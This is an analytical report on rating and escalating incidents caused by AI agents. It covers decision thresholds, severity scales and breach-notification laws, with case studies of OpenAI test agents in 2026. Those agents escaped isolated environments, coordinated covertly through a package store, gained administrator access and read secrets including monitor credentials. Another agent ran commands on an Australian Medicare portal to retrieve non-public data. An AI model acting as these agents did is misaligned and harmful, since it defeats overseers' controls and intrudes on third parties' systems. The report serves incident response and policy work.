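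An incident meets a threshold T if the floor is at least T, and does not if the ceiling is below T. The firm needs more evidence or a probability only when T lies between the two.

Each decision has its own threshold. The firm might replace the database password if the agent read even one record, so a count of 200 is enough to make that decision. Investigators can therefore spend their first hours on evidence that could settle the decisions still open. Once they have confirmed 900 customers, raising the count to 1,100 won't affect the decision to call in the team, though the firm will still need the names later.

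This works only if the lower bound is reliable. If up to 300 of the 900 might belong to the nightly backup job, at least 600 remain and the decision doesn't change. If up to 450 might, the lower bound drops to 450 and the decision has to be reconsidered.

### The escalation rule

When the threshold lies between floor and ceiling, responders have to weigh two mistakes. Let F be the cost of a needless escalation, M the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that the incident is serious. Escalating is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Escalating is the cheaper choice when

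pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M)

If a needless escalation costs $50,000 and a missed one costs $5 million, escalating is worthwhile when the probability that the incident is serious exceeds 50,000 ÷ 5,050,000, or about 1%. The firm should therefore call in the team even if it thinks the incident is probably minor.

M should include only the loss that escalating would prevent. If $3 million of the $5 million has already been lost when the alert arrives, M is $2 million and the cut-off rises to 2.4%.

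A rough range for M is often enough. If M is between $1 million and $20 million, the cut-off is between 4.8% and 0.25%. A firm that estimates p at 10% should escalate anywhere in that range.

The rule also applies separately to each step. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes escalation, which generally means adding resources or changing time frames, from elevation, which means involving more senior managers. These steps have different costs, so they need different cut-offs. If pausing one agent costs $2,000 and would prevent the same $5 million loss, it is worth doing even when the chance of a serious incident is only 0.04%.

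### When waiting is worth the cost

Suppose the billing firm puts p at 10%, and the database's log will arrive in two hours. Escalating now has an expected cost of $45,000, because it has a 90% chance of wasting $50,000. Waiting for the log might avoid that cost.

Whether it is worth waiting for the log depends first on how likely the log is to reveal a serious incident. If it would do so 80% of the time, a clean log would lower the probability of a serious incident (p) from 10% to about 2.2%. That is still above the 1% cut-off for escalation, so the firm would escalate whatever the log showed and gains nothing by waiting.

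If the log would reveal a serious incident 95% of the time, a clean result would lower p to about 0.55%, and the firm could stand down. The firm would still miss a serious incident in 0.5% of cases, at an expected cost of $25,000. Waiting therefore saves $20,000 on average, before counting any harm done during the two-hour wait. In 9.5% of cases, the log will reveal a serious incident that continued during the wait. Waiting therefore saves money only if two more hours of a serious incident would cost less than about $210,000 ($20,000 divided by 9.5%).

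An agent that still has a working password could easily do more damage than that in two hours. If the firm has already stopped the agent, cancelled its credentials and ended any programs it left running, waiting may do very little harm. Losing records that expire during the wait would add to the harm, but the firm can usually copy them within minutes. So it makes sense to stop the agent and copy the records first, then wait for the log if it could change the decision.

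Some security teams let an intruder continue in an isolated system to watch it. NIST warns that delaying containment this way can be dangerous because the intruder may gain more access or compromise other systems. That warning applies strongly to agents that have already escaped one isolated system.

### Three rules for missing facts

The escalation rule needs a value for p, but responders may have little basis for choosing one. Decision theorists have proposed rules that do not use p. The following hypothetical costs show how the choice of rule can change the response.

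| Response | Cost if the incident is minor | Cost if it is serious | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | $0 | $6 million | $5.1 million |
| Call in the full team | $50,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Take the customer database offline | $800,000 | $900,000 | $800,000 |

A firm that plans for the worst credible case picks the response that costs least in that case. Here it would take the database offline, because that has the lowest cost in the "serious" column, $900,000. The firm doesn't have to estimate a probability to use this rule, and a manager under pressure would find it hard to argue for a weaker response. The rule makes sense when the harm is irreversible and the precaution is cheap. But here the firm would risk wasting an extra $750,000 to save $100,000, even if a serious incident was very unlikely. People also disagree about which cases are credible, which is still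 a disagreement about probability.

Minimising expected harm means weighting each cost by its probability. If p is 0.5%, watching costs $30,000 on average and calling in the team costs about $55,000, so the firm should keep watching. Above about 1% it should call in the team, as the escalation rule says, and above about 88% it should take the database offline. This rule uses everything the firm knows, including the chance that nothing serious happened. But p may be a guess, and a firm that doesn't want to escalate can easily guess low.

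Regret is how much more a response costs than the best response would have cost in the same circumstances. If the incident turns out to be serious, a firm that kept watching pays $6 million when it could have paid $900,000, so its regret is $5.1 million. A firm that chooses the response with the smallest maximum regret calls in the team, which never costs more than $100,000 above the best choice. This rule requires no probability estimate and avoids extreme precautions.

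Minimising regret has an odd flaw, though, because the answer can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose there is a fourth response, shutting down the whole company, which costs $10 million if the incident is minor and $100,000 if it is serious. Its maximum regret is $10 million, so the firm wouldn't pick it. But it lowers the best possible cost of a serious incident, which raises the maximum regret of calling in the team to $900,000. Taking the database offline still has a maximum regret of $800,000, so a firm following the rule would now do that instead of calling in the team.

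Expected harm is the best default, because responders can usually agree on a range for p even if they can't agree on a number. If everyone's estimate is above the cut-off, the disagreement doesn't matter. If the range crosses the cut-off, minimising regret is a reasonable tie-breaker, provided the firm compares only responses it would really consider. Worst-case planning is better kept for easy steps such as copying logs and replacing credentials.

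### Alarm fatigue

If a firm rates every incident by the most harm it could have caused, staff will see so many top ratings that they stop taking them seriously. This objection is strong for agents because an agent with a command line and a few credentials can usually reach something important.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or roughly seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of these were OpenAI's deliberate tests. No conversation outside those tests reached the highest severity level. If each escalation had cost $50,000, escalating all 1,000 would have cost $50 million.

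The figures don't show that the ratings were right. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in real use. The company also designed the top level for rare problems such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim. Scheming is hard to establish in the first hours, so such a scale may keep early ratings low even when an agent is doing a lot of damage.

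F should include the cost of alarm fatigue. If each needless escalation makes staff slower to answer the next one, its cost might be $250,000 instead of $50,000, and the cut-off would rise from 1% to 4.8%. The firm should also tell staff that, at a 1% cut-off, about 99 of every 100 escalations that barely qualify will be needless, and that the rule is supposed to work this way.

Separate ratings solve much of the problem. Investigators can use the ceiling rating to see what they still have to rule out. Alerts that wake people should depend on the working rating, not on the ceiling rating alone. Automatic steps that use few resources can run at a much lower cut-off without adding to the workload, as long as they don't send a message each time.

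People outside the firm may need a simpler rating. *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* (2026) proposes a public score from 0 to 10 to counter exaggerated claims about attacks on industrial control systems. Volunteer experts in those systems would agree on the score within 12 hours of the first report. The score is for neighbours, journalists and elected officials, and according to the proposal, the affected company needs more detail. A single number published that early would be safer with a range beside it.

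### How existing scales treat unknowns

NIST recommends a preliminary review to confirm that an incident has occurred, then an estimate of its severity and urgency, which responders refine as they learn more. It sets no numerical scale, but says responders should base decisions on factors such as the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations and data, the stage the activity has reached and how hard recovery will be. When deciding whether to declare an incident, they should consider its "known and assumed characteristics".

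That phrase lets responders act before they have proof, but it doesn't specify which assumptions to make. One team could assume that the agent stopped at the last logged action, and another that it used every credential it could reach. Both would be following the guide. NIST does warn that responders who search only the systems they already know about may underestimate the incident and let it continue elsewhere.

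The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lets agencies report uncertainty more explicitly. Under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, which took effect in 2017, civilian federal agencies report an incident within an hour of identifying it, give their best estimate and update it later. They can enter "suspected but not identified" for a possible loss of data and "unknown" for the method of attack. These entries are better than a blank or a false "no impact", but "suspected" doesn't show whether the incident may have affected 200 customers or 40,000.

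CISA then rates the incident with its National Cyber Incident Scoring System. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains that each of eight categories gets a score and a weight, and the weighted average gives a total from 0 to 100. The categories include the effect on services, the type of data involved, recoverability and the potential impact if the affected organisation's service failed completely.

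A missing answer can lower this average. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public version with made-up weights, counts any blank category as zero and includes a note that the score won't be accurate until every category is filled in. For example, if all eight categories had equal weight and a responder scored four at 60 and left the rest blank, the total would be 30. The true score could be anywhere from 30 to 80. Calculating the score twice, first with the lowest values for the unknown categories and then with the highest, would give a floor rating and a ceiling rating.

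CISA's severity levels combine the size of the harm with its likelihood. A "medium" incident "may" affect public safety or national security, while a "high" one is "likely" to have a demonstrable effect on them. An incident with a small chance of terrible harm could therefore get the same label as one with a moderate chance of limited harm, even though the two may need different responses.

Scales designed for AI incidents are newer. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates harm from 0 to 5, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version covering 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, because the tracker separates direct, indirect and inferred harm within each category. The tracker also has fields for confidence and missing information. Rating direct and inferred harm separately is close to keeping a floor and a ceiling, but an inferred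 rating is a judgment of what probably happened, which may be well below the ceiling.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control all trigger immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. Other incidents have to reach level 4 or 5 on a severity scale and spread across borders. Near misses can lead to a lower-level alert.

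When applied to ten incidents, the rules led to escalation for five, an alert for two and no action for three. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm rated only 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the tokens. A scale based only on confirmed harm would have missed this potential harm.

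The same paper argues that triggers requiring confirmed harm systematically miss cases like this, because the developer may see a dangerous act but not what happens afterwards. Its ten incidents were chosen to cover different risks, so they can't show how often this happens, and other assessors might have rated them differently. But the problem did arise in the Hugging Face attack, where each company at first had only half the evidence.

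Agreement on thresholds is still a long way off. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in companies' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was developing severity-based triggers for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries.

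### Should the agent's conduct have its own rating?

A single severity rating would hide any difference between how much harm an incident caused and how alarming the agent's conduct was. If a faulty script leads an agent to send 40,000 customers the wrong invoice, the harm is large even though the agent did nothing outside its authority. An agent that finds a password in a ticket and uses it without permission has behaved alarmingly, even if it is stopped after reading one record and does little harm.

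A separate rating for the agent's conduct is useful early because evidence of conduct usually arrives sooner than evidence of harm. A transcript can show within minutes that an agent tried to get around a control, while the firm may need weeks to learn what happened to the data. The agent's conduct is also evidence of how other runs of the same model might behave, since they may have the same access and be facing the same obstacle.

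*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes a seven-level scale for grading an agent's actions from the record of its tool calls. Level 0 is harmless behaviour and level 1 is a blocked attempt. Level 2 is a reversible action that affects only the current user, and level 3 is an irreversible one. At level 4 the action affects someone else, at level 5 it expands somebody's access, and level 6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

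In one test, a defence that removed dangerous tools appeared to reduce successful attacks to zero because the benchmark checked only for an email. Rating the results on the severity scale showed that one agent had still sent information to the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event.

The scale rates an incident by the worst action in the log, so a missing action can lower the rating but never raise it, and a rating from a partial transcript is a minimum. Three leading AI models used as judges agreed closely with the scale's automatic scoring overall, but all three rated every level 6 chain of actions as level 4. A responder who relies on an AI reviewer should check separately for chains of actions.

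The scale also rates incidents more by their consequences than by what the agent tried to do. A blocked attempt to delete a hospital's records gets level 1, the same as a blocked attempt to save a harmless note for an attacker. When an agent acts outside its authority, the firm should also record what the agent attempted, because the next attempt may not be blocked.

A firm can rate an agent's conduct without guessing at its motives by recording whether the agent bypassed a control, used access nobody had given it, concealed what it did, or passed access to other agents. The usual argument against rating conduct is that nobody can know an agent's motives during the first hours. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria for that reason, and because the need for a response rarely depends on it.

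METR suggests narrow early investigations to establish basic facts, leaving deeper questions to full investigations that it expects to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants the full investigations to ask whether agents deceived people, whether they colluded and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

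The firm should use the higher of the two ratings to decide how quickly to respond. It should keep them separate when it tells customers what happened, since a high conduct rating doesn't mean that anyone's data leaked.

### OpenAI's three alerts

Three security alerts at OpenAI can test these rules. They came on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July 2026, before anyone at the company had linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

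On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for services it can connect to. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. They also found that agents were using the package store as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

A port sweep alone might have been unremarkable in a test of hacking ability, but the message board and the stepping stone were notable because the agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments. The floor for harm was still low. The ceiling included outside systems, because the package store could reach the internet to download software, and an agent that controlled it might be able to reach the internet too.

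Suppose pausing the test would have cost $100,000 and missing a break-out would have cost $10 million. The cut-off would again be about a 1% chance of a serious incident, and the responders' findings already made it hard to put the chance below that. Under the escalation rule, they should have paused the test. A separate conduct rating would also have supported pausing, since the agents had plainly gone outside their limits even though nobody had found any damage.

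Judging the on-call staff by what came later would be unfair, because the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had obtained administrator access to the package store the evening before the alert, but nothing in the company's account suggests that the responders knew this. A fair test would also need the number of similar alerts that came to nothing, since these three are well known only because of what followed them.

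The company already had some of the missing information. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports. If the on-call staff hadn't heard about this, the company's process is more at fault than they are.

By the second alert, the floor was much higher. While recovering the overloaded package store on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and plugins that could run commands. They concluded that someone had compromised the service at administrator level. That was enough to rate the severity without estimating the ceiling, and OpenAI took the service offline the same day. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident.

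OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, after repairs had closed the known weak points. The repairs did not address the agents' tendency to look for another route, so the firm should have kept its working severity rating high until someone had examined that tendency. Agents were on the internet again within about a day of the restart.

It would be unfair to blame the responders for missing a flaw that was still unknown. But they could have considered the chance that another flaw remained, since the same kind of agent had just found one. Pausing the tests for a few more days would probably have done far less harm than the attack did.

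OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know the message board existed or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, on 27 June. A provisional rating from that day, listing the board as an open question with a review date, could have reached those leaders. Gomez and colleagues recommend assessing incidents with the same root cause together, and these warnings all concerned the same package store.

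The third alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, flagged unusual requests by accounts connected with the package store. It was just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

The delay shows how much harm waiting can allow while agents are still acting. According to OpenAI's timeline, at 14:43 agents stole access tokens and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Just before 16:00, agents gained full control of a machine outside their container, and at 16:48 one created a new administrator account.

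The responders knew less at 12:03 than this list suggests. OpenAI connected the alert with ExploitGym only later, so they may not have known at first which test to stop. They also had no sign of a link to Hugging Face until the next day. But the alert deserved a high working rating from the start, because it involved accounts of a service that had been compromised at administrator level two weeks earlier.

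When OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning and actions raise their most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In effect, this sets a very low threshold for pausing, which is usually easy to reverse. A pause by 12:33 on 19 July would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets, if the alert had counted as severe and the responders had known what to pause. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests by type of agent or task, so that staff can act before they have found the run responsible.

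OpenAI judged the early warnings slightly differently in two documents it published on 26 August. The technical report says that some of the warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post says "should have". For 27 June, "should" is fair even without hindsight, because the responders already had the evidence for pausing the test.

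## When must others be told, and how certain must the responder be?

Most breach laws require notice before an investigation is complete and accept a partial first report. They differ in their notification threshold, the level of harm, or of belief in harm, at which notice becomes compulsory. Nearly all put the duty on whoever holds the data or runs the affected system. When an agent strays into someone else's system, the company running the agent may be the only one that knows, and in 2026 few laws clearly required it to tell the system's owner.

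### Six general laws

The table compares six sets of rules that could apply when an agent reaches data or systems it shouldn't. GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and HIPAA protects health data in the United States. The SEC regulates American securities markets. NIS2 is an EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential and important services, and DORA is the EU's equivalent for finance.

| Law | What starts the clock | Certainty required | Deadline | Partial reports |
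|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness of a personal data breach | Reasonable certainty of a breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Yes, in phases |
| HIPAA | Discovery, or the day reasonable diligence would have led to it | Improper access counts as a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability of compromise | 60 days at most | Yes, with later additions |
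| SEC, Form 8-K | A finding that the incident is material | That a reasonable investor would probably consider it important | Four business days | Yes, with an amendment |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | That it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a month more for a final report | Yes |
| DORA | Classification as a major incident | That it meets set thresholds, using estimates if necessary | Four hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Yes |
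| Australia's data breach scheme | Suspicion starts an assessment; belief starts the duty to notify | Reasonable grounds to believe that serious harm is likely | 30 days to assess, then notice as soon as practicable | Later updates allowed |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing GDPR to require notice to regulators only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk to people, and to extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The current rule stands until the EU adopts that change and it takes effect.

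### What missing logs do under each design

HIPAA presumes harm unless the organisation rebuts that presumption with a risk assessment covering at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data was, who obtained it, whether that person actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. The organisation bears the burden of proof, so missing logs count against it. For example, if a clinic's agent copies 200 patients' records to a public web page that keeps no access log, the clinic can't show that nobody opened the page, so it will probably have to notify all 200 patients.

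HIPAA's presumption that data was compromised applies only if improper access took place. Suppose the agent's password also opened another 39,800 records, and the database log has a two-hour gap. Someone still has to decide whether the agent read those records. A clinic that stays silent about them takes a risk, because it may later have to prove that it sent every notice the law required.

GDPR and Australia's scheme rely on reasonable belief. The European regulators' joint guidance says a company is aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The company may first investigate briefly. In the guidance's example, a company that loses a USB stick with unencrypted data must notify even though it may never learn whether a stranger read the data, because it is reasonably certain that it has lost the data.

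The billing firm from the earlier sections has established that its agent improperly read 200 customers' records, and it can't rule out that the total is as high as 40,000. Under GDPR, the 200 confirmed cases are enough to start the 72-hour reporting period, unless the firm can show that the breach is unlikely to put those customers at risk. Within that period, it can report that about 200 people were affected, state the higher possible figure, and correct both later. GDPR requires only approximate numbers, and only where possible.

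If the firm had evidence only that the agent held a password during two unlogged hours, it would suspect a breach and have a duty to investigate quickly. A firm with poor logs could remain at the suspicion stage indefinitely, while a firm with good logs would have to report the same incident within days. GDPR limits this incentive to keep poor logs by making adequate security a separate duty, and under the guidance, failing to detect a breach in time may violate that duty.

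Australia limits how long an organisation can spend assessing a suspected breach. JWS (2024), an Australian law firm, advises organisations to document the steps they take to finish the assessment within 30 days, and reports that the regulator was getting tougher on slow assessments. But notification is required only if serious harm is likely, which is a higher bar than GDPR's, and a gap in the logs makes likelihood hard to judge. If an organisation still has no answer after 30 days, it should base its decision on what the agent could reach and how well its own search worked, and not stay silent merely because it lacks proof.

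The SEC's rule gives a company the most room to wait, because the four days start only after the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide this "without unreasonable delay", and the SEC has said that a company shouldn't delay the decision because it doesn't yet know an incident's full extent. A company that knows an agent copied its most valuable source code may be able to decide without knowing what else the agent took.

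American courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability together with its size, following the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Basic v. Levinson*. A 5% chance of losing $400 million is an expected loss of $20 million, so it may matter to investors even though the loss probably won't happen. The ceiling of the estimated range is therefore relevant to materiality, provided someone also estimates how likely the upper part of the range is.

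NIS2 uses the ceiling most directly, because it treats an incident as significant if it is "capable of" causing severe disruption or considerable damage. If an agent takes over an administrator account at a company that hosts 300 hospitals' websites, the company may have to send a warning within 24 hours even if no website has failed. The warning can be very short. The company must state, where applicable, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

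DORA requires a bank to estimate when it lacks exact figures. One of its thresholds for a major incident is more than 10% of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 clients. If the bank can't count the affected clients, it estimates from comparable periods. For an outage on a Tuesday morning, it could use the number of clients who normally sign in then. That works badly for an agent reading records, because which records it reads is unrelated to normal customer traffic. A minimum and maximum, or a count corrected for coverage, would be a better basis. If the incident turns out not to have been major, the bank can reclassify it.

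Of the three designs, a presumption of harm gives organisations the best reason to keep good logs, because only records can rebut it. But it produces many notices to people whose data nobody misused. A reasonable-belief standard is a sensible middle course where a regulator also punishes poor record-keeping. A materiality test suits investors, who can do little with minor news, but it poorly protects someone whose password may be circulating.

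### Duties written for AI

AI-specific rules put the duty to notify on the developer, which is more likely to hold the transcripts. But most of these rules either were not yet in force when the agent incidents of 2026 happened or cover only extreme harm.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What starts the clock, and certainty required | Deadline | Partial reports | Internal test agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
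| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Little practical effect before December 2027 | A likely link between a high-risk system and a serious incident | 15 days, or 2 to 10 for the worst harms | Yes | Mostly excluded |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use; voluntary | Awareness that a model was involved, with at least a reasonable likelihood that it caused the harm | 2 to 15 days | Yes, with regular updates | Unclear for models never put on the market |
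| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes, with amendments | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Reasonable belief in the bill passed in 2025; the governor later described the trigger as a determination | 72 hours | A short, plain statement is enough | Probably covered, as in California |

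Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 will cover almost nothing before then. The AI Act also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A lawyer could argue that a test agent on the live internet was working in real-world conditions, but the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, so it is unclear whether the exclusion would apply.

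The code of practice offers developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to meet duties that have applied since August 2025. OpenAI is among the companies that signed it. The code sets a five-day limit for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and a two-day limit for one on serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It then asks for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These staged reports suit an investigation with incomplete records. The code's weakness is that the underlying duties concern models placed on the EU market, and the agents in several of the 2026 incidents ran on models that nobody outside the company could use.

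SB 53 clearly covers internal models, since a report has to state whether the incident involved internal use, but its threshold is high. A critical safety incident generally means death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This trigger depends on the model's conduct, so a developer could have to report an incident with no known victims and no estimate of the blast radius.

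Under the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025, the 72-hour reporting period began when a developer learned of an incident or had facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The governor's summary of the agreed changes refers instead to determining that an incident occurred. Counting from the earlier point is safer for a developer. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it adds annual independent audits, which could reveal whether a developer's records are good enough for it to report on time.

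### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is the best public record so far of what happens between an agent's action and a government's response. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use only. According to the company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in communities across the state of Victoria. The answer was supposed to come from published statistics.

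Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme, Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public interface and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI found the episode while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had an internal record of it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, using an inbox for security tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes the email as five paragraphs long and signed "Best".

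Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, but its staff missed the email on the first day. Emails and texts quoted by Information Age show that staff found it at 2:12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Technical checks of the flaw began the following Monday. On 15 September the agency confirmed the flaw and, according to Bot Mutiny, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber and signals intelligence agency.

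The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the email. By then officials were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time.

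The usual figure for the delay is 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, but the first date is in American time and the second in Australian time, so 83 is more accurate. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI's record of 12 August, and 29 between that record and the email. The public heard 14 days after the email. A legal reporting deadline that runs from when a developer becomes aware could have shortened only the 29 days. Shortening the first 54 would have required monitoring that caught the agent in June.

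### Four accounts of what the agent did

The accounts changed as the incident became public.

| Date | Source | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | OpenAI's email to Services Australia | Read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence of access to credentials |
| 24 September | OpenAI's public account | Accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names |
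| 24 September | Albanese | Also wrote files to an internal server |
| 28 September | OpenAI's full statement | Ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files |

On 24 September, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) treated the writing of files as an allegation that OpenAI's published account didn't support. But OpenAI had reported in its email two weeks earlier that a file had been written. OpenAI disclosed less publicly than it had privately, which made the prime minister's more accurate statement look doubtful.

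The discrepancy over credentials is more serious. OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence the model had accessed any, but said in a statement 18 days later that the model had retrieved some. The email was cautiously worded, but a reader at Services Australia could reasonably have given password changes a low priority. If the credentials opened other systems, those systems should have been included in the ceiling from the start. Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" of the government's network (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

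Both sides agree that they have found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. The government's first public statement, reported in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), was that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". This was well phrased because "at this stage" made clear that the finding was provisional.

### Why OpenAI waited

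OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for its handling of the response and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

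Kwon also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately and send regular updates (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, so nobody can test that claim against this case.

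The choice of inbox caused problems apart from the delay. Albanese called both the timing and the manner of the notice unacceptable, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. His department, PM&C, later found both the timeliness and the method of disclosure inadequate in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

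The review also criticised the government, whose incident procedures worked well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they didn't consider the wider policy questions early. A provisional severity rating with a separate line for the agent's conduct might have helped, because the harm looked small but the conduct was plainly unusual.

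### Which duties would have applied?

On the public facts, it is hard to find a notification law that clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. That doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke any other law.

Australia's data breach scheme covers personal information, and neither side has found evidence that the agent reached any. Any duty under the scheme would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data. If the email gave the agency reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of personal information, it had 30 days to assess the suspicion. It couldn't have started that assessment before the email, because it didn't know about the incident.

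Australia also requires some businesses to report within 72 hours, but only if they have paid a ransom, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*. GDPR and HIPAA don't cover a leak of Australian aggregate statistics. The SEC's definition of an incident covers threats to the reporting company's own systems and the information in them, so a break-in at someone else's server generally wouldn't count.

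California's SB 53 was in force and covers internal models, but nothing in the public accounts suggests deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. The remaining question is whether the model deceived OpenAI to get around OpenAI's controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The accounts describe an agent that got around Services Australia's controls, not OpenAI's. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect.

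The EU code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is the closest match in substance. It is doubtful that the code applies, because OpenAI never intended to release the model and the affected server was in Australia. Even if it did apply, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, and Services Australia might have learned nothing from it.

Australia plans to close the gap. The review recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that the government announced plans in November for mandatory reporting and a new regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government intends "significant penalties".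 The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

A 72-hour rule that counted from 12 August would have required notice by 15 August, 26 days earlier than the email. To be useful, the rule would have to require notice to the owner of the affected system as well as to a regulator. It should also let a developer report without first finding personal data, serious harm or a motive, because those facts take longest to establish.

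### Does a valid credential make access authorised?

The Medicare agent needed no password. In two other Australian cases from the same review, agents used working credentials, which makes it harder to say whether they broke in.

The New South Wales crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool gives every visitor's browser credentials for requesting data. OpenAI's model used the tool and received application settings, operational logs and other technical information as well as crime statistics. In the other case, agents found an exposed key and used it to query the Victorian health department's reporting system. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies.

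Under privacy laws, the test is generally whether the access was permitted, and a working credential proves only that the system let the agent in. In their guidance, European regulators treat it as a personal data breach when an employee uses access his employer gave him to copy customer data before leaving the job. An agent deployed to answer billing questions does much the same thing if it starts exporting customer records, even if every query uses its assigned password.

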